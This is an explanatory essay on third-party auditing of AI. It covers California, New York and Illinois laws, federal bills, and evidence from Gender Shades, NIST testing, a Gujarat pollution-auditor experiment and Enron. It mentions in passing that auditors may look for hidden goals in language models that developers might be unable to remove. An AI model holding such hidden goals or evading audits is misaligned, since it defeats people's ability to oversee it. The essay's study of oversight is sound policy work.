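California has required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, but it has not required audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors on September 9, 2026, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). Both laws cover AI in general, not just frontier models.

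SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating auditors as *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing ways to measure them. Under the enacted text (CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026), the agency must consider applicants' technical staff, how they handle conflicts of interest and their independence from the companies they assess. It must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

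Each applicant for designation proposes the benchmarks and methods it will use, and the agency decides whether to designate it. The law doesn't set its own standard for safe models. In an earlier version, a new state commission would have written minimum standards and advanced safety standards for auditors to apply, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators dropped the commission, and under the final text, no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

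The second law creates a public register of AI auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 1, 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a *covered AI audit* without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

Under that definition, a firm that a developer hires to check its controls for compliance with California's frontier law would have to register. A researcher who tests a public chatbot on her own initiative wouldn't, because the definition covers only those who assess a system on behalf of a third party. METR probably wouldn't have to register for its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports either, since it assesses how dangerous the models are, not whether Anthropic has the controls that California law requires.

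Registered auditors can't have a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, a broader rule than the one in Illinois. They can't audit their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who worked for the auditee in the past 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individuals can't seek or accept a job with the auditee while they are taking part in an audit, but they can apply for one as soon as it ends. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after an audit.

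The auditor's report must list its limitations, including anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess and any gaps in access. This should help narrow the expectation gap, but the report goes to the auditee, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

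### New York, Virginia and the state laws compared

New York's law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Advocates had pushed for compulsory audits in New York and California, but neither law ended up requiring them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that New York requires a single audit when a company first becomes large enough. That appears to be a mistake, since Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds nothing like Illinois's audit requirement in the New York or California law.

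Virginia has passed a law, SB 384, that tells state officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be feasible and what effects it would have, but the law doesn't set one up.

The three frontier laws are otherwise much alike. The table is based on the summaries by DLA Piper and Levi and colleagues.

| | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
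| In effect from | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | More than 50 | 100 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |

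Because a developer publishes its audit report online, people in every state will be able to read it. Illinois's law may therefore give the whole country most of the benefit of an audit law, as long as federal law doesn't override it.

### The proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote both of the main federal proposals. In June 2026 they released a draft of a broad bill, the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire one. The IVO would check the developer twice a year and send the results to the Center, according to a news report on ArcaMax.

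According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, IVOs would check whether a developer complies with the law. They would also judge whether its framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which auditors don't have to do under the Illinois law. An IVO could therefore object to the 80% threshold in the example above. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, so a month of violations could cost ten times the Illinois maximum for a repeat offence.

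Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, in exchange, federal law would override state AI laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the override could cover the frontier laws of all three states. If Congress passed such a law in mid-2027, Illinois might be unable to require any audits until mid-2030, including its first ones in January 2028.

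On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, it would require yearly audits of large developers, starting within a year of enactment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether auditors remained independent of AI companies, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want uniform national standards instead of rules that vary by state. Such standards would seem to require overriding at least some state requirements.

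OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) describes this as the first time the company has backed a federal requirement for outside review. OpenAI has its own reasons to prefer a federal law. It earlier proposed writing the main state laws into federal law and then preventing the states from applying their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Trump administration also strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers.

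Neither proposal had received a full House vote by mid-September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the floor.

If Congress passes a law that doesn't override the Illinois act, a developer could satisfy the act by following the federal rules instead, but only if those rules require audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rules would also be breaking Illinois law.

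### Should the law require audits at all?

The main argument for requiring audits is that companies shouldn't grade themselves. A company under pressure to release a model has a reason to read its test results generously, and even an honest one makes mistakes. When METR questioned Anthropic's account of its training in 2025, Anthropic rechecked it and had to correct it. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state House, compares it to the safeguards governments created for cars, electricity and air travel so that people could trust them.

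A company can stop allowing voluntary reviews if it finds them unpleasant or expensive. The Illinois law requires every large developer to take part, although a developer can still replace an auditor it dislikes.

Some critics think it is too early to require these audits. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but, as Cotra objects, there are none for measuring misalignment. Supporters can answer that the Illinois audit mostly avoids this problem, because an auditor doesn't need to know how to measure misalignment to check whether a company ran the tests it promised. This is a good reply, but only because the Illinois audit is so modest. The objection is much stronger against the Great American AI Act, since an IVO can't judge whether a framework makes risk acceptable until someone decides what "acceptable" means.

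There may also be too few qualified auditors. MultiState notes that the 2028 start gave people about a year and a half to build expertise. If audits are shallow, a few organisations could supply the staff. For example, auditing eight large developers, with six people spending three months on each, would take 12 person-years in total. If each audit took ten people nine months, the total would be 60 person-years every year, and twice-yearly audits could require even more. Many of the people who understand frontier models best also work for the developers or did so recently, so strict independence rules make the shortage worse. A sensible compromise is to let these people advise on technical questions while someone without such ties signs the report.

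Cost is a weaker objection, because companies of this size can easily afford an audit. California's SB 813 already requires its agency to accept audits done for similar rules where practicable, which should reduce wasteful repetition across states. Governments have costs too. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the auditors' register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year, which could drive away the small non-profits that now do much of this work.

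Another worry is that an audit will protect the company more than the public. An early version of California's SB 813 would have let a developer sued over an injury defend itself by showing that a private body had certified the model, which Pillsbury's *California SB813 AI Development Certification* calls a "certification shield". A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could disprove. In the version that became law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a court can weigh it along with the other evidence. The Illinois law doesn't offer a shield either, and it leaves companies' duties under other laws in place.

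Dropping the liability shield was right as long as audits only check compliance. Someone injured by a model shouldn't lose in court just because the developer followed its own weak framework. But without the shield, developers have little reason to take part in California's scheme. They don't have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), and they gain only a piece of evidence if they do.

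Finally, companies may ignore a requirement, as many employers may have done in New York City. That would be harder in Illinois, because outsiders can often estimate a large AI company's revenue and have some idea of how big its models are, whereas they can't see how much weight an employer gives to a hiring tool. From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone will then be able to notice if a company on the list never publishes an audit report.

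## Do audits reduce risk, and does it matter who pays the auditor?

Supporters of the Illinois law expect audits to make AI developers more careful, even though each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. There seems to be no randomised test of whether auditing AI systems reduces harm. The best evidence about AI is a before-and-after study of face-analysis software, in which three companies quickly reduced a serious fault after a public audit. The best evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor comes from an experiment with polluting factories in India. When auditors no longer depended on the factories for work, they filed far fewer false reports, and the factories cut their emissions.

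### A public audit of face-analysis software

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that label a face as male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. In April and May 2017, the three services labelled 88% to 94% of the faces correctly. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but at least 61% of each service's errors.

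The companies received the paper on December 19, 2017, with the company names removed. Fifty-two days later, the *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. The table shows the share of faces each service labelled wrongly.

| | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
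|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 0.0% | not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 0.0% | not tested | 8.7% |

In 2017, error rates ranged from 0.7% to 12.0% for darker-skinned men and from 1.7% to 7.1% for lighter-skinned women.

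All three named companies released new versions within about seven months of receiving the paper, and IBM did so in 66 days. Microsoft and IBM mentioned the study when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that the audit prompted at least some of the work. The companies narrowed the gap while also improving overall accuracy.

IBM measured an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, but it counted only the answers in which the software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and got 17%. A company that chooses the measure after an audit can make a partial fix look nearly complete.

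The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had tested them on these photographs in 2017. Amazon mislabelled 31% of darker-skinned women when it was tested later. If its error rate had been 60% in 2017, it had roughly halved without the company being named, but if it had already been 31%, Amazon hadn't improved at all. The researchers also didn't choose the companies at random. They picked the first three partly for their market share, Amazon because police were using its face recognition, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem and may have been working on it.

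A randomised test would need many more companies. Researchers could test forty in secret, publish the results for twenty chosen at random, and later retest them all. They would have to keep quiet about faults in the other twenty for months, which would be hard to justify if the software were already affecting people. Even repeating the original test is difficult now. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer supplies the photographs because European data protection law covers many of them, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*.

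### What later government tests found

Police and border guards mostly use face software to match photographs, not to classify people by gender. In 2019 NIST tested 189 matching algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, the algorithms often made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. But some algorithms from Asian countries had no such gap between Asian and white faces. In searches of an FBI mugshot database, false matches were more common for African American women, though the fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate.

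These results show that a company could fix the fault the auditors had measured and still sell software with a related fault. The 2018 repairs may have worked, since NIST tested a different task and didn't test finished commercial products.

The government tests continue. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with tables last updated in March 2025, gives the ratio of false matches between the groups with the most and the fewest for each algorithm. It reports failures to match separately because these depend heavily on lighting and camera angle, and the best way to reduce them may be to use a better camera.

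Slides by Grother, the NIST scientist who led the 2019 study, show one American developer's algorithms becoming more accurate between 2017 and 2026. He also warns that old algorithms still in use pose a risk, since an improved version doesn't help people whose police force hasn't installed it. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that gaps between groups were shrinking in the newest age-estimation software. Public testing may have encouraged these gains, but better training methods and more data would probably have produced some of them anyway.

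### Which audits lead to change?

Birhane and colleagues studied audits by academics, journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultants and governments, and found that only some led to accountability. The effects of academic audits were often unclear, although Gender Shades was an exception.

Journalists had the most visible results. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement that stopped Facebook from using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements. They also helped end the use of a formula that had favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants. Campaigners often went to court. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, won an order that stopped Idaho from using an algorithm to cut support for people with developmental disabilities.

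Auditors whose work led to change tended to name a specific target and say exactly what it should do. They put effort into publicity and often worked with the people the system had harmed. Some also had legal power, such as the British data protection regulator, which fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. Birhane and colleagues found that the choice of target and goal mattered more than the details of the testing, whether the auditors came from inside or outside the company, or whether they did the audit before or after release.

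This is sensible advice for auditors, but it isn't strong evidence of cause and effect. The review covered prominent organisations, whose successes are easier to find than their failures, and it counted press coverage as an impact. Journalists also choose stories likely to shock people, so those stories might have caused a scandal whatever methods the journalists used. And a change to a product doesn't always reduce harm. For example, the validation of Epic's improved sepsis model didn't measure whether the model saved lives.

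### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required factories that could cause heavy pollution to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

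Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors probably weren't taking all the samples, even though the regulator could ban those who filed false reports and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them, chosen at random, had a new system:

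- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

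Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The percentages below are calculated from the published estimates.

| Readings over the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the repeat check | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| According to the auditor | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

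Under the old system, auditors concealed about two thirds of the violations. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. For dust and soot from boilers, 73% of the auditors' readings under the old system were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat checks. A reading just under the limit was probably less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

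Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, that would be like moving a factory from the middle of the range to the 42nd percentile, a modest improvement. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten.

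Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each would be weaker alone. Without repeat checks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient, even with some checks. An auditor assigned at random can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover its cost.

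Gujarat has since made some of the changes permanent. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new rules require random assignment and checks on auditors' work. The research funder 3ie, which supported the study, says the revised scheme of January 2015 cites the study. A permanent scheme could work better than a two-year experiment because auditors have more future income to lose, but it could also work worse because factories have longer to find ways around it.

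### How far the result carries over to AI

The experiment is most relevant to audits of classifiers with one clear measure of success. If an auditor reports that a sepsis alarm catches 75% of cases, a second auditor can check that figure on another sample of patients from the same hospital. An impact ratio for a hiring tool is even easier to check, because the second auditor can recalculate it from the same records. A regulator could repeat a randomly chosen fifth of such audits fairly cheaply.

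The repeat check is much harder for an open-ended audit. Two pollution inspectors use the same instruments at the same outlet, but two experts looking for hidden goals in a language model may reasonably use different methods and disagree. Paying them for accuracy could backfire, because an auditor who found a rare fault that the second one missed would look inaccurate and lose money. Both would therefore have a reason to report only what everyone expected.

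Gujarat also had many more auditors to choose from than frontier AI does. In the first year, 42 firms did the audits, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it had room for. Choosing at random between two auditors is not much of a safeguard if one has personal ties to the developer.

Finally, the factories knew how to pollute less, and the regulator was willing to punish them if they didn't. An AI developer may not know how to remove a hidden goal from a model, even if the audit is honest. The threat of punishment can also be missing, as New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law shows.

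### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company in Texas, was one of the largest companies in the United States until it went bankrupt in December 2001. It had used a network of partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, had approved Enron's accounts every year.

In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. The following February, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. When Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from his role on the account.

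Andersen's staff later shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty instructions to the jury, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its clients and staff.

Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners in charge of the audit had built their careers around Enron and had far more to lose than the firm did. Their situation weakens a common defense of letting companies pay their auditors, which is that an auditor won't risk its reputation for one client. An auditor of frontier AI developers would be in an even weaker position than Andersen, because it would have only eight possible clients and losing one could cost it an eighth of its market.

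Pressure from a paying client can bias an auditor's findings without the auditor deliberately lying. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

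An auditor that takes no fee can still depend on the company it audits. METR, for example, depends on Anthropic for access, and losing access could end a project just as losing a contract could.

In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit and created a body to inspect the auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them.

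### What the remedies would cost

With pooled funding, each developer would pay into a fund that pays the auditors, as in Gujarat, so an auditor's fee wouldn't depend on its report. But somebody would have to set the fees. A flat fee works for similar factories, but would be too low for a company with dozens of models or too high for one with a single chatbot. Insurers could pay instead, since they want to know about any fault that might lead to a claim, but they would have less interest in harms they don't cover. Brundage and colleagues think it is urgent to explore alternatives to having the audited company pay.

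Pooled funding won't achieve much, though, if the auditee still chooses the auditor, because a lenient auditor will get more work. *Assignment by a regulator* solves that problem, but the company has to show its secrets to someone it didn't choose, the auditor may lack the right skills, and each new auditor spends time learning how the company works. A reasonable compromise is for the regulator to choose at random among qualified auditors with no conflict of interest, and to keep each one in place for about three years.

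*Cooling-off periods* make people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, whereas the rules for California's register of auditors restrict only moves from the auditee to the auditor. Moves from auditor to developer matter at least as much, because someone who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to audit it leniently now. But an engineer may refuse to become an auditor if that means giving up a year of much higher pay afterwards. Auditors could pay departing staff during the wait, but this would make audits more expensive.

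*Accreditation* is a check that an auditor is competent. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and some firms certify companies under it. In July 2025 two international standards organisations published ISO/IEC 42006, which requires those firms, among other things, to be impartial and to use competent auditors. This should make it harder for unqualified firms to issue certificates.

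But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate assesses how a company manages AI, not how well a particular model works. The developer of a sepsis alarm could have good procedures and a valid certificate even if the alarm missed a third of cases at one hospital. The developer still chooses and pays the certifier. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a separate accreditation programme with different levels and specialities. Any such programme will probably be easier for a large consultancy to join than for a small non-profit.

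*Inspecting the auditors* addresses dishonesty more directly. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, with standards approved by the government, that could take away an auditor's accreditation. Whether inspections deter a dishonest auditor depends on four numbers. Overlooking a fault doesn't pay if

*q* × *d* × *L* > *G*

where *q* is the share of audits that inspectors check, *d* is the chance that they notice the overlooked fault, *L* is what the auditor loses if caught, and *G* is what the auditor gains by keeping the client happy.

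Suppose an auditor can keep a client worth $1 million by ignoring a fault, losing accreditation would cost the auditor $10 million, and inspectors check 20% of audits. If inspectors notice 90% of ignored faults in the audits they check, the auditor's expected loss is $1.8 million, which is more than the client is worth. If they notice only 30%, the expected loss falls to $600,000, and the auditor profits from ignoring the fault. Inspections are therefore a weaker deterrent where experts can't agree on how to measure the risk, because faults are harder to identify. The inspectors also have to come from the same small group of experts as the auditors.

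*Legal protection for outside researchers* supports people who have no client to please. These researchers may break a website's terms of service, or even American computer fraud law, by testing a product in ways its owner didn't intend. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), Buolamwini told Congress she had experienced "corporate hostility" after publishing research on bias in an AI product.

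Brundage and colleagues want legal safe harbours for researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices. The Gender Shades procedure would be a good model. Researchers would tell the company privately what they found, give it time to respond, and then publish. Good faith is hard to judge, though, since a thief caught testing a bank's chatbot could claim to be auditing it. Protection from lawsuits also wouldn't give researchers more access, so they would still miss faults that only insiders can see.

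Audits of classifiers would probably work best with the combination Gujarat tested: assigned auditors, an adequate fee paid from a pool, and repeat checks. For frontier developers, it makes more sense to start with inspections and cooling-off periods, and introduce random assignment once there are enough auditors.

### Audit washing

Critics use the term *audit washing* for an audit that makes a company look accountable without holding it to account. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set the audit's scope. According to Birhane and colleagues, critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis. HireVue announced changes, including an end to its analysis of applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission.

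The Gujarat figures show that a clean report can mean little. Under the old system, at least 34% of the readings that auditors reported as legal were over the limit, not much better than the 44% of all readings that were over it. Under the new system, at least 8% of the readings reported as legal were over the limit. A clean report from either system would have looked the same to anyone who didn't know how the auditor was chosen and paid.

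In Gujarat, the false reports probably misled few officials, because the regulator already thought the audits were useless and barely read them. Hospital patients and job applicants don't have that inside knowledge, so a weak audit may lead them to trust a bad product. It may also lead legislators to think they don't need to act.

Supporters of auditing reply that auditors should state clearly what each audit can establish. With published criteria, a journalist can see that an audit of a hiring tool left out disability. Under the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, an insurer would know that auditors at the lowest level mostly took the company's word. This works for expert readers, but many customers will see only the word "audited" in an advertisement. A law could require companies to show the assurance level and the main exclusions beside any such claim.

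Somebody also has to check that an auditor's work justifies the level it states. A regulator that receives every report can start by looking for suspicious patterns like the one in Gujarat. For example, if an auditor's impact ratios for hiring tools are nearly all between 0.80 and 0.85, the regulator should repeat some of those audits. Employers may have honestly adjusted their tools to stay just above 0.8, so the pattern alone wouldn't prove that the auditor made up the numbers.
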